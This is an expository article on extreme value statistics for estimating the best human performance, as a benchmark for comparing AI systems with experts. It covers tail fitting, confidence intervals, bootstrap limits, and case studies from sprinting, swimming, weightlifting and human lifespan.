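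Each year of an annual competition is a natural block. If the organisers have published only the winner's score each year, an evaluator cannot use standard peaks over threshold, because some of the losing scores may also have been above the threshold. Engineers who inspect heat exchangers face the same problem when they record only the deepest corrosion pit in each tube. *A Bayesian block maxima over threshold approach applied to corrosion assessment* (2025) analyses only the maxima that exceed a threshold, a method intended for blocks of unknown and possibly small size. Many contests also have blocks of unknown size, since the number of serious entrants is often unclear. If the organisers publish full results and entrants are comparable from year to year, an evaluator can use standard peaks over threshold.

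When the data allow both methods, neither is always more accurate. Ferreira and de Haan compared the two in theory using probability-weighted moments, and found that block maxima had the smaller minimum error under many practical conditions, including when ξ was negative. Many statisticians had assumed that peaks over threshold was more efficient because it keeps more of the large observations. Bücher and Zhou report that peaks over threshold with maximum likelihood had the smallest error of the four combinations they compared. These results are for large samples of independent observations, so they do not show that ten maxima from 200 experts would be better than 40 exceedances.

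### Fitting the threshold together with everything else

Once the evaluator has fixed u at 70, the calculation proceeds as if 70 were certainly right. An extreme value mixture model treats the threshold as one more unknown. It joins an ordinary distribution H for the bulk of the scores to a GPD for the tail, and estimates both parts and the joint between them from all 200 scores. If G is the GPD, the share of people scoring x or less is

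- H(x) for scores up to u, and
- H(u) + [1 − H(u)]G(x − u) for scores above u.

*A changepoint approach for the identification of financial extreme regimes* (2019) reports that the first mixture model of this kind, from 2004, used a gamma distribution for the bulk of the data, and that mixture models outperform standard peaks over threshold when the threshold is very uncertain. In a Bayesian version, the analyst states in advance which thresholds are plausible, so the final range for the one-in-N level includes the uncertainty about the threshold u.

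In the formula above, the bulk distribution also determines how many people are in the tail, so describing average experts poorly can distort the estimate for the best ones. A more flexible version makes the tail share φ a separate quantity. *Flexible extreme thresholds through generalised Bayesian model averaging* (2025) sets φ to the observed proportion, 0.2 in the example. For a given threshold u, the tail estimates are then the same as in ordinary peaks over threshold, and the bulk model affects only the choice of u.

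That influence can still distort the tail estimate. When Belzile and Davison fitted mixtures to the Padova rainfall, neither a Weibull nor a gamma distribution described the bulk adequately, and the two gave ξ values of 0.08 and 0.16. In another variant, which blends the bulk and tail gradually, the tail component made up half the mixture even at the lowest rainfall totals. In a test of 200 experts, the 160 scores below 70 would strongly influence where the tail begins, although they come from people who are not contenders for the best. An evaluator who uses a mixture model should at least try a second bulk distribution and check whether the one-in-10,000 level stays near 101.

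## How large are the errors with a few dozen or a few hundred experts?

The estimate that the best of 10,000 professionals would score about 101 came from only 40 scores. Another random sample of 200 experts would have given a different answer. Most of the uncertainty comes from the shape parameter ξ.

### The standard error of ξ

With k exceedances and ξ above −1/2, the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ has a large-sample standard error of

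(1 + ξ)/√k.

In the example, k = 40 and ξ = −0.2, so the standard error is 0.8/√40, or about 0.13. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −0.45 to 0.05. This interval includes zero, so the sample is compatible with a tail that has no endpoint.

The table shows what this means for the best member of the profession. The mean excess is 6.67 points in every row, as in the sample, and only ξ and the matching scale σ vary between rows.

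| ξ | σ | One-in-10,000 level | Members expected above 105 | Chance that nobody is above 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 8.67 | 96 | 0 | 100% |
| −0.2 | 8.00 | 101 | 0.06 | 94% |
| −0.1 | 7.33 | 109 | 3 | 5% |
| 0 | 6.67 | 121 | 10 | below 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 6.33 | 129 | 15 | below 0.01% |

The AI system scored 105. If ξ is −0.2, it is probably better than everyone in the profession. If ξ is 0, about 10 people are better, and the best of them would beat it by about 16 points. Raising ξ from −0.2 to −0.1, a change of less than one standard error, lowers the chance that nobody is better from 94 percent to 5 percent.

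Forty scores are too few to show which row is right. If they follow the fitted curve closely, the likelihood-ratio statistic for comparing ξ = −0.2 with ξ = 0 is below 2, and it would have to exceed 3.84 to reject ξ = 0 at the 5 percent level. The evaluator would need about 125 exceedances to have an 80 percent chance of rejecting ξ = 0 when the true value is −0.2, which means testing about 630 experts if the threshold stays at 70.

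### Why the formula fails for 24 experts

Suppose the evaluator tests 24 people and five of them score above 70. If the estimate of ξ is again −0.2, the formula gives a standard error of 0.8/√5, or 0.36, and an interval from −0.90 to 0.50. With the same mean excess as before, the estimated score for the best of 10,000 is about 84 at the lower end of this interval and nearly 370 at the upper end.

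Even this interval is too optimistic, because the formula is a large-sample approximation and there are only five exceedances. Part of the interval also lies below −1/2, where the formula does not apply. The fit itself may fail. *Elemental unbiased estimators for the Generalized Pareto tail* (2013) notes that with small samples and negative ξ, the likelihood sometimes has no peak. *Analytical Conjugate Priors for Subclasses of Generalized Pareto Distributions* (2023) notes that with few exceedances, the search for a peak may not converge, and may be inaccurate when it does. Five exceedances are also far below the minimum of about 20 that Belzile and Davison suggest. An evaluator with 24 experts is better off with the rank-based bound, which needed no tail model, although it allowed for up to 1,170 people ahead of the system.

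### Intervals for the best score

The estimate of the scale σ also has a standard error, σ√(2(1 + ξ)/k), which is 1.6 points in the 200-expert example. The errors in σ and ξ partly cancel, because samples that give too high a σ tend to give too low a ξ (the correlation is about −0.8). Together they give the one-in-10,000 level a standard error of about 7.5 points.

The textbook interval, 101 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from about 87 to 116. But the best of the 200 experts would typically have scored about 92, so the bottom of the interval is impossible. The top is too low, because a curve with ξ = 0 fits the data acceptably and gives 121.

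Profile likelihood allows for asymmetric errors. For each candidate value of the one-in-10,000 level, the software finds the best-fitting curve that has that level. The interval contains every candidate whose curve fits almost as well as the best curve overall. For 95 percent confidence, the candidate's log-likelihood can be at most 1.92 lower. For 40 scores spaced evenly along the fitted curve, the interval runs from about 93 to about 160. At the upper end, about 35 members of the profession would be ahead of the AI system.

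Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, tested symmetric and profile likelihood intervals on simulated data. They drew 1,800 observations, fitted the GPD to the top 20, 40 or 60, and estimated the expected maximum of 9,000 observations. The true value was above the symmetric interval's upper limit about 30 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. Working on a logarithmic scale reduced this only to 20 to 30 percent. They conclude that symmetric intervals "should never be used" for such estimates. Profile likelihood intervals did much better but tended to be too low, and the true value could exceed their upper limit more than twice as often as intended.

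The estimates of ξ and of the expected maximum were also too low on average at all three sample sizes, so an evaluator would tend to underestimate the best humans and exaggerate the AI system's lead. Belzile and Davison got more accurate upper limits from a further correction to the likelihood, but the intervals were about 1.25 times as wide with 60 exceedances and up to twice as wide with 20. They recommend this correction for samples of more than about 50 exceedances. Their simulations extrapolated to a group five times the size of the sample, whereas going from 200 experts to 10,000 means extrapolating to a group 50 times the size.

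Small samples of block maxima pose a similar problem. Bolívar, Díaz-Francés and Ortega (2010), in *Profile Likelihood Intervals for Quantiles in Extreme Value Distributions*, found that profile likelihood gave adequate intervals with 25 to 100 maxima. The usual symmetric intervals included the true quantile too rarely and tended to underestimate it.

An endpoint is even harder to estimate. Belzile and Davison fitted the GPD to the ages of Italians who had lived to at least 105. Using the more than 900 people who passed 106.5, they estimated a maximum human lifespan of 138 years, with an interval from 125 to 300. The corrected likelihood raised the interval's upper limit to 597. The endpoint estimator of Fraga Alves and colleagues doesn't require estimating ξ, but it has the same difficulty. Its errors do not follow a bell curve when ξ is above −1/2, and it converges very slowly when ξ is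 close to zero.

### Priors, L-moments and pooling

A prior on ξ can narrow the interval by ruling out implausible tails. According to Belzile and Davison, estimates of ξ in applications are rarely below −0.3 and very often close to zero. Suppose the evaluator uses a bell-shaped prior for ξ with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. Combining it with the 40 exceedances gives an estimate of −0.14 and an interval from −0.29 to 0.02, which still includes zero. With only five exceedances, the prior would supply about 93 percent of the weight in the estimate. There is also little reason to assume that values typical of rainfall apply to expert skill.

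L-moments are averages of the ordered scores with different weights, closely related to the probability-weighted moments used earlier. One of them, the L-skewness τ, measures the asymmetry of the excesses and gives the shape directly:

ξ = (3τ − 1)/(1 + τ).

A τ of 0.25 gives ξ = −0.2. L-moments don't square or cube the top score, so a single outstanding expert affects them less than it affects ordinary measures of skewness. But they add no information about the people who were not tested.

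Pooling results from several tests adds information about ξ. If the evaluator gives ten different tests, gets 40 exceedances on each, and can assume that all ten share the same ξ, the 400 exceedances reduce the standard error to 0.04. The interval for ξ becomes −0.28 to −0.12, and the one-in-10,000 level lies between about 97 and 107 if the evaluator treats the mean excess as exact. But the tests may not share the same ξ. A test with a low maximum mark may have quite a different tail from a timed task with no limit. And if the same 200 people take all ten tests, the results are not independent, so the gain is smaller.

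### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

The bootstrap is a common way to get error bars without a formula. The analyst draws a new sample of 200 from the 200 observed scores, allowing repeats, and recalculates the estimate. After this has been done thousands of times, the spread of the estimates approximates the sampling error. The method works well for an average but not for a maximum.

No resampled score can be higher than the best observed score. The probability that a resample includes that score at least once is

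1 − (1 − 1/n)^n,

which is 63 percent for n = 200 and stays close to that however large the sample gets. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) uses this to prove that the bootstrap is inconsistent for a maximum, meaning that it stays wrong even with unlimited data. The true sampling distribution of the maximum is smooth, while the bootstrap piles up on a few observed values. With 200 experts, the resampled maximum is one of the top three observed scores 95 percent of the time. The resulting interval would stop at the sample maximum, around 92, and exclude the best member of the profession almost by construction.

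The standard textbook case uses the sample maximum to estimate the unknown upper endpoint of a uniform distribution that starts at zero. The main remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws fewer scores than the original sample contains, say 30 out of 200. *moonboot* (2024), a software package for this method, uses the textbook case as a test. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) credits a 1986 paper by Swanepoel with the conditions under which the method gives the right distribution for a maximum. The analyst still has to choose m and convert the errors of a sample of 30 into those of a sample of 200, and for a maximum that conversion depends on ξ.

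Resampling is less of a problem when the estimate does not depend on a single observation. *Bootstrapping Estimators based on the Block Maxima Method* (Bücher and Staud, 2024) proves that the ordinary bootstrap works for estimators fitted to maxima from separate blocks. For peaks over threshold, the analyst can also keep the observed scores below the threshold and draw those above it from the fitted GPD, so simulated scores can exceed the best one observed. Belzile and Davison describe a version in which the number of exceedances varies between simulated samples, as it would between real ones. But if the fitted ξ is too low, the simulated tails will be too short as well.

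### What the intervals leave out

All these intervals assume that the GPD holds exactly above the chosen threshold and that the scores are measured on the right scale. They also don't account for the noise in each person's score.

The usual intervals treat the threshold as given. Checking a few other thresholds helps, but Belzile and Davison point out that estimates from nearby thresholds are strongly correlated, because they use mostly the same scores. Agreement across ten thresholds is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement across ten independent samples. In the example, raising the threshold from 70 to 80 would also double the standard error of ξ to 0.25.

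Slow convergence to the GPD causes an error that testing more people at the same threshold will not remove. The interval just gets narrower around the wrong number. If scores are normally distributed, the error would probably be small for the best of 10,000 people, but it would matter more for the best of a million or for an endpoint.

Rounding mostly interferes with checks of whether the GPD fits. Forty whole-mark scores between 70 and the low 90s must include ties, because there are fewer than 25 possible values. Belzile and Davison note that the standard tables for the Anderson–Darling test, a common check of fit, are valid only for unrounded data. With rounded scores, an evaluator who relies on those tables may reject a good model because of ties. Evaluators should therefore simulate rounded scores to find out how the test behaves.

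The choice of scale is harder to deal with. Taking the logarithm of every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but it changes the spacing of the top scores and therefore the extrapolation. For the fitted tail in the example, refitting by probability-weighted moments after taking logarithms gives ξ = −0.28. In marks, the one-in-10,000 level falls from 101 to 100, but the endpoint falls from 110 to just under 105. A human could therefore in principle beat the AI system's score of 105 under the original fit, but not under the logarithmic one.

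The choice of scale changes the estimate for the best living expert more if the evaluator assumes an exponential tail, ξ = 0. Fitting this tail to the marks gives 121 for the best of 10,000. Fitting it to their logarithms gives 137, and the number of people expected to be ahead of the AI system doubles from 10 to 20. Physical quantities have natural units, but nobody can say whether the gap between 80 and 90 marks represents the same difference in skill as the gap between 90 and 100. *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling* (2010) is devoted to this problem. An evaluator can at least repeat the analysis on every scale that seems reasonable and check whether the conclusion holds.

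### When the endpoint belongs to the test

Suppose the test in the example had stopped at 85 marks. About four of the 200 experts would have reached the maximum, along with about 190 members of the whole profession. The AI system would also have scored 85. No statistical method could determine whether it was better than any of those 190 people, because the test had no harder questions.

A ceiling can also distort ξ without any obvious sign. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied how toxic the worst outputs of four language models were. Each model completed 30,000 prompts, and the classifier Detoxify gave each completion a toxicity probability between 0 and 1. Many very different toxic texts got almost the same score, just below 1.

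With the threshold at the 95th percentile, the estimates of ξ were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails, and a score that can't exceed 1 can't have those. At the 99th percentile, the estimate for one model, Mistral-Nemo, was −1.01, close to the value for a uniform distribution. Zhou then replaced each probability s with its logit, ln(s/(1 − s)), which spreads out the scores crowded near 1. With logits, the estimates for the four models at the 99th percentile ranged from −0.18 to 0.00, and the GPD passed the test of fit for all of them.

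An evaluator could apply the logit to the percentage of marks on an exam, but a perfect score has no finite logit. The logit also can't recover differences that the exam failed to measure. The evaluator can measure those differences by adding harder questions before testing anyone.

### Checks against known answers

The ceiling was one of three false positives in Zhou's study. The question was whether two language models could have the same average toxicity, and the same average among their worst tenth of outputs, but different values of ξ. Before the main runs, Zhou fixed a protocol with five requirements:

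- The two models have practically equal means.
- Their worst tenths of outputs have practically equal averages.
- There are at least 500 exceedances per model.
- The GPD passes a test of fit.
- The estimates of ξ are stable at neighbouring thresholds.

A pair that met all five also needed non-overlapping intervals for ξ and a difference of more than 0.10.

The most striking error came to light because of the sample-size requirement. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, and therefore 100 exceedances, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. The GPD passed the test of fit in every condition, but with 30,000 prompts the difference of 0.28 shrank to 0.009. The 200-expert example has only 40 exceedances, fewer than the pilot had.

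The remaining false positive came from the choice of threshold. Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, and one pair appeared to differ by 0.139 at the 97th percentile. No pair passed at the other four thresholds, so the result failed the stability requirement. An analyst who had checked only the 97th percentile could have published the false positive without realizing it.

No pair met all the criteria, so the study does not show that the protocol can find a real difference between models. Zhou tested whether the protocol can detect differences in simulated tails with known values of ξ. When the values were equal, the pass criteria falsely indicated a difference in at most 4 percent of trials. With 1,500 exceedances in each group, they detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90 percent of trials. By the standard formula, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes at least 1,570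 exceedances per group, and detecting a difference of 0.20 takes about 393.

Tail fits can be accurate at much longer range when data are plentiful. *Web Scale on a Budget* (Meivar and Avidan, 2026) showed this for image search, where the task was to find pictures of a particular object in a collection with 100 million unrelated images. To predict accuracy on the full collection, the researchers used a small random sample of the unrelated images. For each search, they fitted a GPD to the scores of the roughly 200 unrelated images that the system rated most similar to the target, and estimated how many of the 100 million would outrank a correct picture. This resembles estimating how many members of a profession would outscore an AI system, except that the researchers could check the answer.

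For one image model, the true accuracy on the full collection was 0.266 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate from a sample of 50,000 images was off by 0.005. The error rose to 0.09 with 10,000 images and to 0.15, more than half the true value, with 5,000. Each sample had about 200 exceedances, so the standard error of ξ hardly changed. But those 200 were the top 0.4 percent of the largest sample and the top 4 percent of the smallest, so with smaller samples the fit started lower in the distribution and had to extrapolate further. In the expert example, the 40 exceedances are the top 20 percent, so the fit starts even lower, but the extrapolation from 200 people to 10,000 is far shorter.

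Averaging also accounted for much of the accuracy. When fewer than one in several million unrelated images would outrank the correct picture, individual estimates correlated with the truth at only about 0.4 on a logarithmic scale, but the errors largely cancelled over about 6,000 pictures. Averaging might similarly help an evaluator estimate the share of many tasks on which an AI system beats the best humans, but a claim about one task would carry the full error. Meivar and Avidan ruled out positive values of ξ because their similarity score can't exceed 1. Even so, between 20 and 31 percent of the fitted endpoints were below the correct picture's score, which implies that no image could ever outrank it. They call this a coarse approximation for borderline cases.

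Evaluators rarely have the full population to check their estimates against, and general measures of predictive accuracy are little help. In *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026) cite proofs that no proper scoring rule (a measure that rewards honest probability forecasts) applied to the full data can reliably separate forecasts with different tail shapes. Two forecasts can have different values of ξ and almost identical scores. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger propose scoring only the top observations, each divided by the threshold, but their method covers only heavy tails.

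de Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2025), in *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing*, test the extrapolation itself. They start a few places below the top of the sample and use the model to predict the next-highest value, then the next, up to the maximum. At each step an imaginary gambler bets on whether the prediction will be too high or too low. If the model is right, the gambler's wealth is a martingale, which means that no betting strategy can be expected to make money. If the model keeps missing in the same direction, the gambler tends to get richer. They choose the threshold that leaves the gambler with the least.

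They used the method to win a 2025 competition in which entrants had four runs of a climate model and had to estimate how often three kinds of extreme rainfall occurred in 50 runs. Each kind had occurred at most once in the four runs. For one of them, the betting test with three rounds favoured thresholds at the 90th or 99.5th percentile, but the quantile-quantile plots looked better at the 99.9th, and they trusted the plots. They estimated 0.12 events per run, half the true figure of 0.24. The test's preferred thresholds would have given 0.22 and 0.26.

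de Vilmarest and Wintenberger attribute part of the mistake to a bias in such plots: the highest observation is on average above the quantile it is plotted against, even when the model is correct. Their own test has little power, however. Changing the number of rounds from three to five changed which threshold looked best, and three rounds are too few to reject even a model with large, consistent errors at any conventional level of confidence.

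## How well have these methods estimated the limits of human performance?

Sport provides a slower test of these methods. For about twenty years, statisticians have published estimates of the fastest time or heaviest lift a human could achieve, and athletes have had the chance to beat them. These limits are endpoints, so they are relevant to the fifth claim at the start, that an AI system exceeds anything a human could do. An endpoint is harder to estimate than the best score among 10,000 living people, but sport supplies far better data than a test of 200 experts.

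### The 100 metres

*Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (Einmahl and Magnus, 2006; journal version 2008) defined an ultimate world record as the best performance possible with the knowledge, equipment and drug laws of the time. A new kind of shoe could therefore allow a faster time without proving the estimate wrong. Three later studies returned to the 100 metres. *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory* (Einmahl and Smeets, 2009) used more recent personal bests. *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory* (Gruisen, 2017), a bachelor's thesis, updated the 2008 data. *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (Einmahl and He, 2025) included several race times for each athlete.

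| Study | Results used | Men's limit (seconds) | Women's limit (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einmahl and Magnus | Personal bests of 970 men and 578 women, to April 2005 | 9.29 | 10.11 |
| Einmahl and Smeets | Personal bests set from January 1991 to June 2008 | 9.51 | 10.33 |
| Gruisen | Personal bests of 1,217 men and 715 women, to May 2017 | 9.55 | 10.29 |
| Einmahl and He | 25,244 times by 5,618 men and 11,654 times by 2,528 women, 1991 to 2023 | 9.56 | 10.34 |

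Between the first study and the last, the fastest men's time in the data fell from 9.78 seconds to 9.58, the world record that Usain Bolt set in 2009, but the estimated limit rose from 9.29 to 9.56. The gap between the fastest time and the limit shrank from about half a second to 0.02 seconds.

A lower ξ accounts for much of the change. The 2008 study estimated ξ at −0.11 for men, and Einmahl and He at about −0.20. If the mean excess over the threshold stays the same, that difference alone brings the endpoint 40 percent closer to the threshold. Gruisen, who got −0.29, suggests that most of the athletes added since 2005 had fairly weak personal bests, so the top times stood further apart from the rest and looked closer to a limit. The studies also chose their thresholds differently. Einmahl and Smeets minimised the theoretical expected error, Gruisen looked for a stable stretch of the plot,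 and Einmahl and He took the median result across thresholds from the top 3 to the top 7 percent of times.

The error bars narrowed too. Science 2.0's *How Fast Can A Human Run The 100 Meter Sprint?* gives Einmahl and Smeets's 95 percent lower bounds as 9.21 seconds for men and 9.88 for women, 0.30 and 0.45 seconds below their estimates. Einmahl and He's bounds are 9.49 and 10.20, 0.07 and 0.14 seconds below theirs. If those bounds are right, both of the 2008 limits were too fast. Even with this much data, the bounds still depend on the choice of threshold. Using only the top 5 percent of times would have moved the women's bound from 10.20 to 10.11.

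The women's 100-metre record provides a modest check on the method. Florence Griffith Joyner ran 10.49 seconds in 1988, before the period that Einmahl and He's data cover, and the fastest woman in their data ran 10.54. They estimated a limit of 10.34 seconds. A limit slower than 10.49 would have been wrong, because Griffith Joyner had already run that time.

### Using several times from each athlete

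Some runners are consistently faster than others, so their times don't all come from a single distribution, as the standard method requires. Einmahl and He instead applied heterogeneous extreme value statistics to up to five annual best times per athlete. This method gives each athlete a separate distribution with its own endpoint, and the ultimate record is the best of these endpoints. Only the average of all the distributions needs to have the kind of tail that extreme value theory usually assumes.

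They also measured how much the athletes differ. The fastest 1,000 men's times are about 4 percent of all the men's times. If all the athletes were alike, then for any time in the top 1,000, about 4 percent of the same man's other times would be there too. The actual average was 63 percent for men and 64 percent for women.

These differences make the estimate more precise. The usual formula treats the number of very fast runners in the data as random. Einmahl and He treat the athletes as given, so only each athlete's own times are random. Pollsters similarly get steadier results by fixing the numbers of young and old respondents in advance. For the 100 metres, treating the athletes as given cuts the estimated variance of the endpoint by about 35 percent, and therefore its standard error by about 19 percent.

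The gain is legitimate here because the data include nearly everyone who has run fast since 1991. It would be small with a small sample of experts, because an evaluator who tests 24 people five times each learns more about those 24 but very little about the other 9,976 members of the profession.

### Which estimates have new records tested?

Gruisen reproduces the limits from the 2008 study for 21 men's and women's events. Between October 2007 and the middle of 2017, athletes broke the world record in eight of these events. Seven of the new records stayed within the estimated limit, but in the men's marathon Dennis Kimetto ran 2:02:57 in 2014, faster than the estimated limit of 2:04:06.

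The 2008 estimate of ξ for the men's marathon was −0.27, which implies a tail that ends abruptly. With newer data, Gruisen got −0.17 and a limit of 1:59:55. One failure in eight is a reasonable result, because a point estimate of a limit can easily be somewhat too strict. Einmahl and He describe their own limit as a 50 percent confidence bound that runners may well beat. But the seven successes are weak evidence of accuracy, since no one would beat a limit that is far too generous either. Bolt's 9.58 did not beat the 9.29-second estimate for the 100 metres, but that estimate was probably about a quarter of a second too fast.

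Claiming that nobody will break a particular record is riskier. A news release about the 2008 study, carried by SooToday, singled out two javelin records as apparently unbeatable. One was Osleidys Menendez's 2005 throw of 71.70 metres, which Barbora Spotakova beat in 2008 with a throw of 72.28 metres. The study had scored the quality of Menendez's record at 0.98 out of 1. This score estimates the chance that a fresh group of athletes of the same size would contain nobody better. In theory, such scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across events, so the highest of 26 should be about 0.96 by luck alone. Anyone who picks out the most impressive record will therefore find one that looks unbeatable.

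### Swimming, and a suspicious record

Spearing and colleagues took the 200 fastest swimmers in each of 34 events between 2001 and 2018 and assumed that ξ was the same for every event. From these 6,800 times, they estimated ξ at −0.147, with a 95 percent interval from −0.152 to −0.143. This interval is probably too narrow, because many swimmers compete in several events and the times come from only about half as many people. Spearing and colleagues say that this could double the variance. Doubling the variance in the standard-error formula from the previous section gives an interval from about −0.18 to −0.12, which still excludes zero.

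Pooling the events made this possible. The women's 50 metres freestyle alone gave an estimate of 0.000, with an interval from −0.173 to 0.013, so 200 exceedances were too few to show whether that event had a limit.

For the men's 100 metres breaststroke, the model's estimated limit was 53.81 seconds. Adam Peaty's best time in the data was 57.10, and in 2019 he set a record of 56.88. That record fits the model but hardly tests it, because it is still three seconds slower than the limit. In most swimming events the estimated limit is 5 to 7 percent faster than the record, compared with 0.2 percent in the men's 100 metres sprint. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the gap found in one activity applies to another.

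Equipment also affects what counts as the best human performance. In 2008 and 2009, swimmers set many records in full-body suits that the sport then banned. Spearing and colleagues found that the suits made very fast swims more frequent but did not change the shape of the tail. Ten of the records set in the suits still stood when they wrote, but only two would still have been records after they adjusted the times for the suits.

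The same models can help judge whether a record is unusual given earlier results. In September 1993 the women's 3,000 metres world record fell from 8:22.62 to 8:06.11, an improvement of 3.3 percent. Leonelli (2026), in *How much can a human being lift?*, cites a 1995 study in which Robinson and Tawn asked whether that record was anomalous. Checking whether the record lies inside the confidence interval for the fastest possible time is a weak test, because a wide enough interval includes almost any time. A stronger test is to calculate the probability of an improvement at least that large, given that somebody broke the record.

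Spearing and colleagues expected the next record in a swimming event to be 0.5 to 0.9 percent faster than the last. Using their estimate of the shape parameter ξ, the probability of an improvement of 3.3 percent or more is about 1 in 500 if the average improvement is 0.7 percent, and about 1 in 70 if it is 0.9 percent. These figures are only a rough guide for running, where the distribution of improvements may have a different tail. Even when an improvement has a low probability under the model, the cause could be better training, drugs or a poor model.

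### Weightlifting, where athletes choose the test

The studies above treat a recorded result as a measure of what the athlete could do. In Olympic weightlifting, the result also depends on which weights the athlete chooses to attempt. Competitors get three attempts at each of two lifts, the snatch and the clean and jerk. They declare the weight before each attempt, and only the heaviest success in each lift counts. A lifter who succeeds at 180 and 185 kilograms and fails at 190 is credited with 185, but might have managed 188.

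Leonelli analysed 117,892 attempted lifts by 5,040 athletes at 141 international competitions between 2017 and 2026. In about half of the cases, the athlete lifted one weight and failed at a heavier one, so their true capability lies between the two. In most of the others, the final attempt succeeded, so the result is only a lower bound on capability. Most of the heaviest lifts are in this second group.

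In the model, each athlete has an unobserved capability on the day, which Leonelli defines as the weight at which a first attempt would succeed half the time. Among athletes of the same bodyweight, capability follows a mixture model with a GPD tail and an estimated threshold. Each attempt is less likely to succeed as the weight rises. The declared weight is also evidence of capability, because lifters know their own strength. After a successful first attempt, the second succeeds about 60% of the time whether the lifter adds two kilograms or ten, which suggests that those who add more had more in reserve. The model also links each athlete's results across competitions.

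The next table compares the resulting ceilings with those from the same tail model fitted only to each athlete's best successful lifts. All weights are in kilograms.

| Lift | Heaviest since 2019 | Ceiling from best lifts alone | Ceiling from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's snatch, bodyweight 110 | 200 | 212 | 206 |
| Men's clean and jerk, bodyweight 110 | 242 | 257 | 245 |
| Women's snatch, bodyweight 86 | 127 | 150 | 143 |
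| Women's clean and jerk, bodyweight 86 | 161 | 180 | 187 |

The men's ceilings are 1 to 3 percent above the heaviest lifts, and the women's are 12 to 16 percent above. For both men's lifts, the model puts the probability that a ceiling exists above 0.999. For the women, that probability is slightly lower, at 94 percent in the clean and jerk and 96 percent in the snatch.

Lower bounds on capability can lead to ceilings that are too high because the best results include luck. An athlete whose day ends with a success has often just lifted a weight that he or she would make only about half the time. Such days produced between 76 and 84 percent of the top one percent of lifts, compared with 39 to 49 percent of all results. Treating these lifts as pure capability stretches the tail, which raised the men's ceilings by 6 and 12 kilograms. It lowered the ceiling for the women's clean and jerk, but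 that tail is the least certain of the four.

Gruisen found a similar effect in a simulation with a known endpoint. Adding random measurement errors to 5,000 values made two standard estimators far overshoot the endpoint. Test scores also include luck, so an evaluator who ignores it could overestimate the ability of the best experts. The small-sample bias described in the previous section has the opposite effect, making the best experts look worse than they are.

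The near-certainty about the men's ceilings depends on an assumption about how much lifters' strength varies between attempts. Competition results provide little information about this variation or about how far below their limit lifters declare, so Leonelli fixed the variation at a standard deviation of 3.6 percent, based on laboratory studies of repeated maximal lifts. When he had the model estimate it for the men's snatch, the fit improved enormously, but it implied that athletes open 17 percent below their capability and that there is no ceiling. He rejected this fit because it contradicts the laboratory measurements. Varying the standard deviation within the range he considers plausible moves the ceilings by at most five kilograms.

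Linking each athlete's results had the opposite effect to the one in Einmahl and He's study. When Leonelli added this link to the best-lift analysis, the probability of a ceiling fell to 0.82 for the men's snatch and 0.79 for the men's clean and jerk. This is because he treats athletes as draws from a population, so thirty competitions by one champion count mostly as evidence about one person, whereas Einmahl and He take the athletes as given. An evaluator who wants to generalise from 200 tested experts to 10,000 is also treating the tested experts as draws from a population.

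Leonelli checked the model by simulating competitions from it. The simulations reproduced 36 of the 40 heaviest lifts across bodyweights, but their top results were generally too low, and he concludes that the ceilings are more likely too low than too high. One real lift, 233 kilograms by a 94-kilogram man in 2017, was about 5 kilograms above the model's ceiling for that year. The ceiling applies to capability, so a lucky attempt can exceed it.

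The estimates also depend on which years are included. Leonelli used results from 2017 onward, partly because retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics had revealed 61 doping violations in the sport. Including results back to 1998 raised the women's estimated limits by 14 and 9 kilograms and the men's by only 4 and 5.

### The dispute over a limit to human lifespan

Research on extreme old age shows that experts can disagree about the sign of ξ even with large data sets. Here, a negative ξ means that the risk of death climbs ever more steeply as a person approaches a maximum age, while a ξ of zero means that the risk levels off and there is no maximum age.

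Einmahl, Einmahl and de Haan (2019), in *Limits to Human Life Span Through Extreme Value Theory*, analysed about 285,000 Dutch residents who died at 92 or older and concluded that lifespan has an upper limit for both sexes. Rootzén and Zholud (2017), in *Human life is unlimited – but short*, found that survival after 110 was consistent with ξ = 0 and that the chance of living another year was slightly below 50%. Barbi, Lagona and colleagues (2018), in *The plateau of human mortality*, found that death rates in Italy levelled off after 105.

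These studies can disagree partly because they start at different ages. The risk of death rises steeply through the nineties, so a tail fitted from age 92 will tend to have a negative ξ even if the risk levels off later. Starting at 105 or 110 avoids this problem but leaves far fewer people, which is why the interval for the Italian limit in the previous section was so wide. Fraga Alves and colleagues applied their endpoint estimator to the oldest women on record, but the estimator assumes that a limit exists, so it cannot settle whether there is one.

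The disagreement matters less for the ages that people are likely to reach. If people who reach 110 have a slightly less than even chance of surviving each further year, fewer than one in a thousand of them will reach 120, even if lifespan has no limit. An evaluator may likewise be able to estimate the score of the best living expert without knowing whether human skill has a limit.

### How far expert work resembles sport

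Sport's biggest advantage is that the best performers are in the data. Ranking lists cover almost every fast sprinter in the world, while a sample of 24 or 200 experts will probably miss the best member of the profession. Sport also has far more results in the tail. The top 5 percent of Einmahl and He's men's times contains about 1,260 observations, compared with 40 exceedances in the 200-expert example. For the same ξ, the usual formula gives a standard error more than five times as large with 40 observations as with 1,260.

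Seconds and kilograms are natural units with no maximum, but analysts still have to choose a scale. Einmahl and He converted times into speeds, while Spearing and colleagues used the times themselves, and the two scales can give different limits. The scale for test marks is more arbitrary and often has a ceiling.

Expert work changes faster than sport. The 100 metres was the same distance in 1991 and 2023, and statisticians know when the rules on swimsuits changed. In expert work, new software can make a task easier within a year, and a published test question may soon be useless for measuring skill. An evaluator can partly compensate by giving everyone the same tools and testing them over a short period, but this leaves fewer results to analyse.

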